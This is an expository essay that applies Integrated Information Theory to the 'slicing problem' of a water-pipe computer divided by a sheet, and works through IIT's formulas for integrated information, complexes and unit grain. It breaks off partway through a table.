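# Integrated Information Theory and the Slicing Problem: One Computation, One or Two Conscious Systems?

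## The water computer that can be cut into two identical computers

The slicing problem is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A thin sheet slides into a running computer and divides it, without adding any matter, into two computers that each run the original computation. If the original computer was conscious, is there now one experience or two? Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) devised the case in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* to challenge theories on which the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of.

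One of the theories they name is Integrated Information Theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness belongs to physical systems whose parts constrain one another as a whole. IIT has explicit rules for deciding where one conscious system ends and another begins, a question most theories leave to intuition, so it should be possible to work out the answer under IIT.

### Experience, computation and hardware

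The puzzle concerns phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give as examples the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy emphasize a first-person perspective, some locus at which awareness can take place. This emphasis matters because their puzzle is about counting, and loci can be counted. As they acknowledge, the puzzle doesn't arise for someone who believes that the universe contains only one conscious subject and that the boundaries between people are an illusion.

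The puzzle also depends on separating a computation from the thing that carries it out. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level is what the system achieves, such as multiplying two numbers. The algorithmic level is how it represents the numbers and the procedure it follows. Karatsuba's algorithm, for example, multiplies large numbers in fewer steps than the method children learn at school. The implementation level is the physical structure that carries out the procedure, such as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's example of a wooden computer with a hand crank. Two machines can be the same at one level and differ at another. Campero and colleagues give the example of bubble sort and merge sort, which both put a list in order but use different procedures, either of which can run on any make of laptop.

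Computational functionalism is the view that computational organisation determines whether a system is conscious. Most versions hold that only the first two of Marr's levels matter, and that the implementation level is irrelevant as long as the hardware can run the algorithm. These theories are substrate-neutral, so if silicon can support consciousness, anything else that supports the same computation can too. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy target this commitment. Anyone who holds it has to accept that a large enough arrangement of water pipes could be conscious, and water is convenient for their argument because a stream can be divided lengthwise into two.

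### Building the computer

The water computer uses pipes instead of wires. A stream of water in a pipe stands for 1, and an empty pipe stands for 0. The basic components are logic gates, which take two of these values as inputs and produce one as output.

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the water version, two input pipes release streams towards each other, and a cup between them surrounds the mouth of an output pipe. When only one stream is running, the water flows past the cup and leaves the machine through a drain. When both are running, they collide, and the water gathers in the cup and leaves through the output pipe. A further mechanism siphons off the excess water so that the output stream has the same volume as each input stream and can serve as a 1 for the next gate.

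Swapping the drain and the output makes an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Colliding streams now fall into the drain, and a stream that meets no other continues to the output pipe.

These two gates together give a third, NAND, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The two inputs, a and b, first go through an AND gate, and the result then enters an XOR gate alongside a stream that never stops running:

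NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

If a and b are both 1, the AND gate produces a stream that collides with the permanent one, and all the water goes down the drain. Otherwise, the AND gate produces no stream, and the permanent stream passes through.

| a | b | AND(a, b) | XOR(a, b) | NAND(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

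NAND is the useful one because it is universal, meaning that enough NAND gates can compute any Boolean function (any rule that turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1). For example, feeding the same value into both inputs gives NOT. The machine also needs a clock to keep its gates in step. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest drawing water from a swimming pool through a motorised valve that opens and closes at a fixed rate. To avoid electricity, the valve could be replaced with a Pythagorean cup, which empties itself each time the water reaches a certain height. Within the limits of its memory, the machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can.

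The water computer would be absurdly large, and it would malfunction so often that it would need heavy error correction. The authors admit both points, but their argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. They also claim that an analog version would work, with the volume of flowing water representing a quantity. Slicing that version is less clean, because a sheet that halves a stream also halves the number it represents. The two halves therefore run the original computation only if the proportions between streams carry the information. The digital machine avoids this problem because a stream represents 1 whether it is thin or thick.

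### Inserting the sheet

The gates can be sliced because their design fits on a flat page, the plane in which the streams meet, collide and drain away. A real gate also has depth, at right angles to the page, but the water behaves the same way at every depth. The front half of an AND gate is therefore already a complete AND gate with thinner streams, and so is the back half. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the gates redundant in the Z-direction.

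The builders cut a thin slit at the edge of every pipe and gate, and another down the middle of the pool. A rigid sheet plugs each slit so that no water leaks out. When somebody presses the "slice/unslice" button, the sheets move into the water, parallel to the page and halfway through the depth of the stream. They lie along the flow, so water keeps running on both sides. This divides the machine into two subsystems, A and B, each of which performs the computation that the whole machine was performing. Pressing the button again withdraws the sheets, and the streams rejoin.

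Since the sheet and its housing are part of the machine from the start, pressing the button does not change the amount of matter. This makes the machine bigger than it needs to be, but it allows a single movement to divide the pipes, gates and clock at once. In older puzzles about splitting or merging brains, a sceptic can always suppose that the experience changed at some point during the extensive surgery, but this design leaves very little room for that reply.

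To show that A and B are causally independent, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine adding food colouring to one side. That side changes colour and the other stays clear. This test shows only that no water crosses the sheet. Their second illustration shows that the sheet also gives the halves the capacity to do different things, even if they never do when the machine runs normally. Green water enters the front of a sliced AND gate through one input, while blue water enters the back through both. The front half outputs 0 and the back half outputs 1. Without the sheet, the two flows would mix and the gate would have one output.

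An earlier version of the case depends mainly on that capacity. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers a conscious computer made of copper wires. He first imagines a plane running along the axis of each wire, placed so that no current happens to cross it. He then replaces the plane with a thin sheet of insulation, and finally pulls the two halves of every wire far apart. The result is two computers and, he argues, two streams of experience. Neither drawing an imaginary plane nor separating halves that were already insulated can have produced the second stream, so the insulation must have. Yet the electricity flows just as it did before the insulation went in, because no current was crossing the plane. The insulation changes only what would happen if something blocked the upper part of a wire. Before, current would have gone around the obstacle through the lower part, and now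 it cannot. Bostrom concludes that something like these counterfactual dependencies must be involved in distinguishing one mind from two.

The same holds for water. If you block the front half of an unsliced pipe, water from the back will spread into the space beyond the blockage, but with the sheet in place it will not. If nobody blocks a pipe, A and B behave just as the front and back of the unsliced machine would have. It seems strange that the number of minds should depend on an event that never occurs, and some philosophers reject the idea because they think experience depends on what a brain actually does. Campero and colleagues wonder in a footnote whether the insulator is needed at all, since the pattern of activity that makes up the computation seems to be there already in the top half of the wires and again in the bottom half. If matching activity were all that counted, though,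 the unsliced machine would have contained two minds from the beginning, and presumably many more, one for each way of dividing its depth. Appealing to counterfactuals avoids this conclusion, because the front and the back cannot compute independently of each other until the sheet goes in.

### One experience or two

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "noon" contains two types of letter, n and o, and four tokens, the individual letters on the page. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy apply the distinction to experiences. On the token reading, every physical instance of a conscious computation has its own experience, so the sliced machine has two. On the type reading, one conscious entity corresponds to one kind of computation. A and B have identical inputs, processing and outputs, so there is still a single experience, now with two machines as its physical basis.

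Bostrom, writing about duplicate brains, calls the corresponding positions Duplication and Unification, and he defends Duplication. His case is partly moral, but he also objects that Unification makes your experience depend on events with no connection to you. Your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else in the universe, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a sequence of states that some brain in a distant galaxy has already gone through. He also argues that if the universe is large enough to contain every possible human experience, Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Observers who measure the cosmic background radiation get 2.7 kelvin far more often than 3.1, and we take this as a reason to believe 2.7. If identical experiences count only once, the two readings are equally frequent.

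Zuboff (1990) defends Unification in *One Self*. He imagines you and your duplicate lying side by side while somebody swaps the pieces of your bodies one at a time. No single swap seems to move you to the other side, yet after the last one you and the duplicate have in effect changed places. He concludes that you occupied both places throughout. Bostrom replies that two indistinguishable streams of experience exist at every stage, whether we say that the two brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter. His reply seems right about the number of experiences. Zuboff's argument is about who has them, and one could accept his answer and still count two experiences.

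Each reading of the water computer has a consequence that many people will not want to accept. On the token reading, one cut yields two minds, a cut through each half yields four, and ten rounds yield 1,024. The doubling can continue until the streams are too thin to flow, and withdrawing the sheets merges all the minds back into one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit, a conceptually simple manipulation that increases the number of identical conscious entities in a system with no material change in its mass. They expect some readers to object that a rich experience should not be so easy to produce, or that the total amount of experience should be related to the amount of matter that supports it.

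The type reading avoids this result as long as A and B remain exactly alike. It cannot rely on the halves being close together, because we can imagine machinery that moves them any distance apart while they keep computing in step. The problem arises when their computations start to differ, as they would if somebody diverted one small stream in B. The type theorist could then take three positions.

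One answer is that any difference between A and B, however slight, makes a second mind, because they are running different computations. But diverting a trickle of water is at least as trivial as inserting a sheet. The exploit still works if one slices the machine many times, with the added step of disturbing each slice differently.

Another is that the second mind arrives by degrees, so that B contributes a growing fraction of an experience as it drifts away from A. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that A and B are related symmetrically, and nothing determines which supplies the original experience and which supplies the addition. They also find it unclear what a fraction of an experience means when counting first-person perspectives. If the machine implements a human mind and the alteration affects only the part responsible for vision, does the original subject see something extra, or is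 there a partial second subject who only sees? Bostrom is willing to accept fractional quantities of experience, but he starts from the token reading and considers machines whose parts are unreliable or only partly duplicated.

The remaining position is that a second mind appears once the differences pass some threshold. A tiny change at the threshold would then create a whole mind, so the exploit would still work there.

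Only the gradual view rules out exploits altogether, but it leaves boundaries between minds that nobody knows how to draw. Theorists must therefore choose between sudden multiplication and vague boundaries, and the type reading avoids the first only if they accept the second. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that a theorist may accept either consequence, and they do not claim to refute anyone. They ask only that theorists say which consequence they accept and what follows for ethics. They also assume that the machine holds exactly one mind before the sheet goes in. A theory with its own rules for counting minds has to derive that number as well as the later one.

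### Why IIT is among the targets

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed IIT in 2004. The theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified and having definite limits, and works out what a physical system must be like to account for them. These requirements concern causes and effects within the system, specifically how much its present state constrains its own past and future, and how much of that constraint is lost if the system is treated as a collection of separate parts. The theory uses a quantity written Φ ("phi") to measure how much consciousness there is.

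Researchers disagree about IIT's scientific standing. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested IIT against a rival theory by recording brain activity in 256 people. They did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the cortex that IIT's supporters had predicted, though they consider the theory's mathematical core hard to test directly. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that the core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that IIT accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms, and that the accusation of pseudoscience reveals a crisis in the computational paradigm their critics favour.

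Gómez-Emilsson and Percy include IIT because, as they understand it, the theory specifies a causal structure but usually no particular physical material. This places it at Marr's algorithmic level, so the water computer argument can apply to it. Campero and colleagues place it at the level of implementation. Water gates can affect one another and, if suitably arranged, for example in a two-dimensional grid of XOR gates, may have a Φ above zero. Inserting the sheet would then produce two causally separate systems, each with the same Φ as the original. Since IIT attaches consciousness to individual sets of causal connections, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer that it leads naturally to the token reading, and so to the exploit. They acknowledge that a conscious computation under IIT may consist of many steps, each with its own state of consciousness, and may require steps that feed back on one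 another, but they consider this unimportant to the argument. They do not calculate Φ for any water circuit, sliced or whole. They assume that each half has the same causal structure as the uncut machine, and therefore the same Φ.

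## How the theory finds a conscious system from causes and effects

Integrated information theory has a procedure for finding conscious systems, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave out. It starts from a description of how the parts of a system influence one another and identifies which sets of parts, if any, each support a single experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure, and a 2025 revision changes one of its formulas. Both versions are short enough to work through by hand for a loop of two parts that copy each other.

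### From experience to physical requirements

IIT starts from a "zeroth axiom" that experience exists. Albantakis and colleagues consider this irrefutable because anyone who doubts it is experiencing doubt. They then list five further properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and they match each axiom with a postulate, a requirement on the physical system. Their example of an experience is that of a person who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

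| Axiom | In the example | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | The system's units must have cause-effect power |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the person having it | The system must have this power over itself |
| Information | The wall is a wall, and it is white | The system's state must single out one cause and one effect |
| Integration | The left side of the scene does not appear separately from the right | The system must do so as a whole, and not merely as separate parts |
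| Exclusion | It includes the scene in front and not the wall behind the person's head | The system must be one definite set of units |
| Composition | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

IIT treats cause-effect power, the capacity to be changed by something and to change something, as the criterion of physical existence. A unit is an element with two or more states that someone could set and observe independently of the other elements. The procedure is easiest to follow with the units already given, although it is not obvious which parts of a real machine qualify as units or when several small units should count as one macro unit.

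The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, which describes an earlier version of the theory, points out that epiphenomenalists think experiences are real and have causes but no effects. They can therefore accept that experience exists and deny that whatever exists must have effects. Tononi answers that the postulates are an inference to the best explanation, since a system's power over itself is the most satisfying account of how an experience can exist for itself. A similar gap between the exclusion axiom and the exclusion postulate matters more for the slicing problem, because IIT uses that postulate to count conscious systems. You could agree that your experience has definite limits without agreeing that those limits lie wherever a certain quantity is highest.

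### A table of what would happen

The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix, or TPM. For every state in which somebody could put the system, this table gives the probability of each state one step later:

p(next state | do(current state))

The "do" means somebody sets the units to that state instead of waiting for the system to reach it. This separates influence from correlation. Two lamps on the same timer always light up together, but if you switch one on by hand, the other stays dark, so neither lamp influences the other.

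A TPM has a row for every state, including those the system never enters, so IIT can account for the counterfactuals on which Bostrom's version of the case depends. A sheet of insulation that changes only what would happen if something blocked a wire can still change the table. The 2023 journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes a network of five units in which Φ is 22.26 when a unit called E is on and somewhat lower when E is off. If somebody locks E in the off position, so that it could not have been on, the conscious system shrinks to the other four units and Φ drops to 3.35, even though E does nothing different at that moment.

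IIT also assumes that the units are conditionally independent given the previous state:

p(next state | s) = p(next state of unit 1 | s) × p(next state of unit 2 | s) × …

Here s is the current state of the whole system. Units can influence one another from one step to the next, but not within a single step. Given s, one unit's next state provides no further information about another's. Two elements break this rule if they share a faulty component that sometimes flips both at once. The justification is that it must be possible to observe and manipulate physical units separately.

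The two-unit loop satisfies the assumption. Units A and B can each be in state 0 or 1, and at every step each takes on the state that the other has just had. The rows of its TPM are current states, the columns are next states, and each state lists A first:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **01** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **10** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **11** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

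Suppose that both units are now in state 1. The next state will be 11, and the previous one must have been 11 too.

Most systems are part of something larger, so the theory has to exclude outside influences. For each candidate set of units, Albantakis and colleagues hold every other unit fixed in its current state, as a background condition. The background can still affect how the candidate behaves. For example, if an AND gate has one input inside the candidate and one outside, it copies the inside input when the outside input is 1, and outputs 0 whatever the inside input is when the outside input is 0. But because the outside unit is held fixed, its influence does not count towards the candidate's power over itself.

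The journal version treats the past more carefully, because an outside unit may have been in a different state one step ago. It uses the present state of all the units to calculate how probable each earlier background state was, then takes a weighted average over those states. This gives one TPM for causes and another for effects, with the background in the effect TPM still fixed in its present state. When only the loop is considered, there are no outside units, so the two TPMs are the same.

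### How far the present narrows the future and the past

The next step is to measure how strongly the system's current state s points to a particular next state e. IIT calls this intrinsic effect information:

ii_e(s, e) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

The term p(e), the chance probability of e, is the average probability of e over all the current states the system could be in. Every state gets equal weight, however rarely it occurs, because the aim is to measure what the system can do rather than what an observer usually sees.

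The logarithm measures informativeness, which is how far the current state raises the probability of e above chance. It is multiplied by selectivity, which lowers the score when the current state leaves other outcomes open. This weighting makes the result differ from ordinary information in bits, so the unit is the intrinsic bit, or ibit. In the loop, state 11 leads to 11 with certainty. The average probability of 11 over the four possible current states is 1/4. The intrinsic effect information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 ibits.

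For a possible earlier state c, the corresponding formula is

ii_c(s, c) = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

The fraction compares the probability of the current state s given c with its probability by chance. The factor in front is the probability that c came before s, calculated with Bayes' rule from the assumption that all earlier states are equally likely. In the loop, only 11 leads to 11, so this side also comes to 2 ibits.

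A system has many possible effects and causes, but the information postulate requires one of each. IIT selects the effect e and the cause c with the highest intrinsic information, on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". In the loop, e and c are both 11.

Selectivity makes the measure sensitive to noise and redundancy. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) starts with a system of four deterministic units in which every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. Its current state has 4 ibits of cause information and 4 of effect information. If one unit follows its rule with a probability of only 0.6, both figures fall to 1.95 ibits. The drop is larger than the single ibit the unit contributed before, because its uncertainty scales down the contribution of the whole set. If the unit is reliable but follows the same rule as one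 of its neighbours, two earlier states could have led to the current one, which then has 1.5 ibits of cause information and 3 of effect information.

### Testing whether the system is one thing

Intrinsic information alone doesn't show that a system is a unity. Two unconnected units that each copy their own previous state also score 2 ibits as a pair, but they do nothing together. IIT therefore measures how much of a system's power disappears when the influence between its parts is removed.

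A partition divides the units into two or more parts, with every unit in exactly one part. For each part, it severs the inputs from the rest of the system, the outputs to the rest, or both. Severing a connection here means replacing its signal with random noise. If X is the set of units whose input to unit j has been severed, x is one of their possible joint states, and y is the current state of the units that j still hears from, then

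p_θ(next state of j | s) = average over all x of p(next state of j | x, y)

The label θ identifies the partition. Multiplying these probabilities across all the units gives the TPM of the partitioned system. The test is a calculation on the TPM and leaves the machine unchanged. Pushing a sheet into a water computer, by contrast, changes the machine, so the test must be repeated on a new TPM.

The losses on the effect and cause sides are

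φ_e(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p_θ(e | s) ]

φ_c(θ) = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p_θ(s | c) ]

where e and c are now the effect and cause selected earlier. Negative values count as zero. The integrated information for the partition, φ_s(θ), is the smaller of the two losses, because IIT requires a system to be irreducible both in how it is affected and in what it does. The principle this time is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

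Partitions have a direction because influence can run one way. Suppose B copies A, but B doesn't affect A. Cutting any connection from B to A changes nothing, so the loss is zero and the pair is not a single system. Marshall and colleagues argue that a real part of a system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. As a result, φ_s is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. It is therefore zero for a circuit that only passes signals forward, however sophisticated the circuit's output.

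A system has many partitions, and the theory judges it by the weakest. The raw losses are not comparable, however, since a partition that severs few connections will usually do less damage than one that severs many. IIT divides each loss by

N(θ) = sum over the parts of (units in the part × units whose input to it is severed)

The theory divides the loss from each partition by the number of connections that the partition could sever, whether or not they all exist. Marshall and colleagues prove that this number is also the largest loss the partition could cause. The division helps to find where a system naturally separates. When only a few connections join two large groups of units, detaching one unit at the edge might cause the smallest raw loss, but separating the two groups causes the smallest loss per possible connection.

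The minimum partition is the one with the lowest ratio. The system's φ_s is the loss across that partition, taken before the loss is divided to give the ratio. If several partitions tie for the lowest ratio, the minimum partition is the one with the largest undivided loss, φ_s(θ) (*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, 2026).

The loop has only three different cuts. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B has an even chance of being in state 1 at the next step, while A is still certain to be in state 1. The probability of state 11 falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2, or 1 ibit.

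| Severed connection | Probability of 11 afterwards | Loss (ibits) | N(θ) | Loss ÷ N(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The cause side gives the same figures. All three ratios are 1, so the tie rule selects the cut with the largest loss, and φ_s for the loop is 2 ibits. For the pair of units that copy only themselves, every cut leaves the probability of state 11 at 1, so φ_s is 0.

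When partitions tie for weakest, the theory chooses the most damaging one, and the published results depend on this rule. The journal version reports a φ_s of 1.74 ibits for a ring of six units, in which each copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.982. Dividing the ring into two groups of three severs one working link out of nine possible connections if the cut runs in one direction, and two out of eighteen if it runs in both, so the ratios tie again. Two severed links give 0.982⁶ × 2 × log₂(2 × 0.982), which is just under 1.75 ibits, and one would give half as much. Changing the tie rule would halve the values for the ring and the loop but leave both positive.

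### Choosing between overlapping systems

Many sets of units in the same network can have a positive φ_s, and these sets often overlap. By the exclusion postulate, overlapping sets cannot all be conscious. The set with the highest φ_s is a complex, the substrate of one experience, and every other set that shares a unit with it is excluded.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three noisy units, a, B and C, where the lower-case letter means that a is off. The pair aB has a φ_s of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and a alone has 0.06. (The journal version, which treats the background differently, gives 0.04 for a.) The pair is therefore the complex. The three-unit system is also integrated, and an engineer might reasonably describe it as one device, but under IIT it has no experience of its own. C still influences a and B as part of their surroundings.

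After finding the first complex, the procedure sets its units aside and searches the rest for the next, repeating until it finds no more. Marshall and colleagues apply it to eight units, all at least weakly linked. Unit F, which has a strong connection to itself, is a complex on its own with a φ_s of 0.49. Five other units form a complex at 0.12, and the last two form one at 0.06. The group of five shows how much the arrangement of connections matters. Its strongest links run in a circle. When the researchers build the group one unit at a time, φ_s stays low through the first four because the group can always be cut at a weak point, and it rises substantially only when the fifth unit closes the circle.

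A network can contain several complexes because each one only needs a higher value than the sets that overlap with it. The pair at 0.06 therefore qualifies despite the much higher value elsewhere in the network. Causal contact alone does not merge complexes, so the three here remain separate even though weak links run between all of them.

The theory needs a separate rule for overlapping sets that tie in φ_s. In Marshall and colleagues' version, neither set is definite, so they exclude each other and the search continues without them. Albantakis and colleagues choose the next-best set that isn't tied with another. Sets that share no units don't need such a rule, because they can both be complexes even with exactly the same φ_s.

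The only candidates in the copying loop are A, B and the pair. To assess A alone, we hold B at 1. A will then be in state 1 at the next step whatever its current state, so it has no effect on itself and its φ_s is 0. The same is true of B. The pair is the complex because it has the highest φ_s, 2 ibits. Strictly, the search should also cover different grains, meaning different sizes of unit and lengths of time step, but this example takes the units and time step as given.

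### What the experience is like

Under IIT, there are as many experiences as complexes. Comparing these experiences requires examining the causes and effects of subsets of units within each complex. A subset contributes a distinction, with its own integrated information φ_d, when it has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect that agree with those of the whole complex. Distinctions contribute relations, each with a value φ_r, when their causes or effects concern the same units in the same states. The distinctions and relations make up the Φ-structure, and their values sum to Φ. According to IIT, the experience is identical to this structure. The structure's shape corresponds to what the experience is like, and Φ corresponds to how much experience there is.

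In the loop, A is in state 1, which implies that B was in state 1 and will be in state 1. This is a distinction of 1 ibit, and B supplies another about A. The pair adds no distinction, because its causes and effects reduce to those of A and B separately. Each distinction's cause and effect concern the same unit in the same state, and this overlap counts as a relation of 1 ibit. The two distinctions and two relations give a Φ of 4 ibits, while φ_s is 2 ibits.

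φ_s and Φ can diverge much further. The ring of six copying units has a Φ of only 7.65, since each unit contributes one distinction and few of the distinctions overlap. In the same paper, six units with more varied connections have 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. A high Φ does not help a set of units to become a complex, however. As *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* explains, candidates compete on φ_s. The number of experiences and their richness are separate results, and two separate copies of the loop could have Φ-structures of the same shape while remaining two complexes.

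### Why a perfectly predictable system no longer qualifies

The 2 ibits for the loop depend on a definition that IIT's developers have since changed. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) begin with a single unit that always copies its own state and is now in state 1. An experimenter can set it to 0, watch it stay there, and conclude that its state makes a difference. But if nobody interferes, the unit can only have been in state 1 and can only remain there. They argue that, from the unit's own perspective, its state makes no difference because it has no alternatives.

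They therefore add a second requirement. The quantity that IIT 4.0 called intrinsic information becomes "specification", and alongside it they introduce "differentiation", which measures how far the system leaves other states open to itself:

effect differentiation = −log₂ p(e | s)

cause differentiation = −log₂ p(c | s)

Intrinsic information, now written ii, is the smallest of the four values: specification and differentiation, for the cause and for the effect. The new system integrated information is

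φ_s = min { φ_c, φ_e, ii }

with φ_c and φ_e measured across the minimum partition as before. The peer-reviewed version, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026), appeared in the journal *Entropy* in April 2026, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) already uses the revised measure to study noisy networks.

With this change, the copying loop is no longer a complex. State 11 leads to 11 with a probability of 1, and −log₂ 1 is 0, so differentiation is 0 and φ_s falls from 2 ibits to 0. The same calculation rules out any deterministic set of units, however large or densely connected. A completely random system is not a complex either, because it specifies nothing. For a single unit that copies itself with probability p, Mayner and colleagues find the highest φ_s, 0.427 ibits, at p = 0.744.

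A noisy version of the loop does keep a positive value. Let A and B each copy the other correctly with probability p, making independent errors, and let both be in state 1. For p above 1/2, the selected effect is still 11, which now has a probability of p². The chance probability is still 1/4, so

specification = p² × log₂(4p²) = 2p² × log₂(2p)

differentiation = −log₂(p²) = −2 log₂ p

The cause side is the same. Severing one connection costs p² × log₂(2p), and severing both costs twice that, so the ratios tie as they did before and the tie rule selects the larger loss. That loss equals the specification, which leaves

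φ_s = min { 2p² × log₂(2p), −2 log₂ p }

With p = 0.9, specification is 1.62 × log₂ 1.8, or 1.374 ibits. Differentiation is only 0.304 ibits, and φ_s takes this value.

| Probability of copying correctly | φ_s before the revision | Differentiation | φ_s after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.932 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 1.374 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| 0.77 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.739 |
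| 0.6 | 0.189 | 1.474 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The revised value peaks at about 0.75 ibits, when each unit makes a mistake nearly a quarter of the time. φ_s can also be positive when only one unit is unreliable. If A copies perfectly and B copies correctly with a probability of 0.9, φ_s is 0.152 ibits. In each of these cases, A and B each have a φ_s of 0 alone, so the pair is the complex whenever its φ_s is positive.

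When units are not perfectly deterministic, the revision may change the size of φ_s more often than it changes which units belong together. Mayner and colleagues reanalyze the richly connected six-unit network at different values of K, a parameter that makes the units more deterministic as it rises. All six units form a single complex once K exceeds about 0.775, but differentiation does not begin to limit φ_s until K reaches about 2.839.

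Mayner and colleagues respond to the objection that it is strange for a theory to deny consciousness to a machine because it works too reliably. They reply that this indeterminism is part of what it is for a system to have alternatives, not a defect added from outside. They also describe how it can arise in larger units from randomness at a finer scale, fluctuations in the surroundings, or the many microscopic arrangements that correspond to one large-scale state. Still, the revision fits poorly with the TPM. Differentiation counts only the alternatives that remain open from the present state, while the TPM includes every state an experimenter could impose, whether or not the system would ever reach it.

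The gates in Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's idealised water computer always give the right output, so at the level of its gates the computer has a φ_s of 0, whether the sheet is in or out. The gates in a real machine would sometimes err. Differentiation adds up across independent units, so a million gates that each err once in a million steps have about 1.44 ibits of differentiation in total. But a positive φ_s also requires the gates to influence one another in a way that no partition can sever without loss.

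## Choosing what counts as one unit

Unlike the copying loop, a stretch of water pipe doesn't come with its units already labelled. You could treat it as a single unit that is wet or dry, as a front half and a back half, or as a stack of thin layers. The number of conscious systems in the uncut machine may depend on which description is right.

Six stretches of pipe form a ring. Each passes on the state of the one before it, with the same reliability as the ring of six copying units that had a φ_s of 1.74 ibits. If each stretch counts as one unit, the ring is one system of six units. But each stretch can also be described as two units, a front half and a back half. If each half responds only to the matching half of the stretch before it, the twelve units form two rings that never influence each other. Each ring has the same TPM as the original six units and therefore the same φ_s of 1.74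 ibits, while the twelve units together have a φ_s of 0. Dividing each stretch into a hundred independent layers would give a hundred rings, even before anyone inserts a sheet.

Twelve units that influence one another across the depth of the pipe could belong to a single complex, so more units do not always mean more systems. Whether IIT implies one mind, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy assume, depends on its rule for choosing a grain.

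### The rule for grain

A unit in a brain could be anything from a whole region to a neuron, a molecule or a quark, and the time step could last minutes or microseconds. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the grain that counts, meaning the choice of units and time step, is the one that gives the system made of those units the highest φ_s. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a procedure.

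IIT begins with micro units, the smallest elements whose states anyone could set and observe. A micro unit has exactly two states, because distinguishing a third would require an internal mechanism, and the unit would then have finer parts. A macro unit combines several micro units, or several time steps, into one unit. To define it, you specify its parts, the number of steps it spans, and a mapping from the states of its parts to its own state. If it spans several steps, you also assign to it any outside elements that carry its influence, and no other macro unit may use them.

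Macro units must also have two states. If they had more, causal detail from the finer level would enter the coarser description, and no partition between macro units could remove it. A stretch of pipe can therefore be a unit with two states, wet and dry, but not one with three, such as empty, half full and full. In the analog version of the water computer, where the amount of water represents a quantity, one pipe would have to contain several units.

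A group of parts must itself be integrated to count as one unit. Treated as a small system in its current state, the group must have a φ_s above zero. Its φ_s must also exceed that of every subset of its parts, and of every other system that you could build from them at the same or a shorter time step. Marshall and colleagues call such a group "maximally irreducible within". Unlike a complex, a unit does not need to have a higher φ_s than the larger systems that overlap it. A unit belongs to a larger system, which may well have a higher φ_s, and that should not disqualify it from being a part.

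The search for macro units starts from the micro units. Each group that passes the test becomes a candidate macro unit. Candidate units combine into new candidate systems, some of which may become units at a still coarser level. The search for complexes then covers the admissible systems at every grain.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate the restriction with four units in a square, all off. Each unit strongly influences its horizontal neighbour and weakly influences itself. In one version, vertical neighbours have no connection. Each unit alone has a φ_s of 0.024, while a vertical pair has 0, so the pair cannot be one unit. In another version, a unit that is on raises its vertical neighbour's chance of being on by 0.01. The vertical pair now has a φ_s of 0.005, but it still fails because one of its members alone has more. The pair qualifies only when they increase the vertical influence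 to 0.25. Without this test, they argue, a theorist could build a macro unit, and then a conscious system, out of parts that hardly interact.

### When two gates count as one

The smallest example in which a macro unit has more integrated information than its micro units has just two micro units, A and B, both off. Each behaves like an unreliable AND gate whose inputs are its own state and the other unit's.

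| A now | B now | Chance that A is on next | Chance that B is on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
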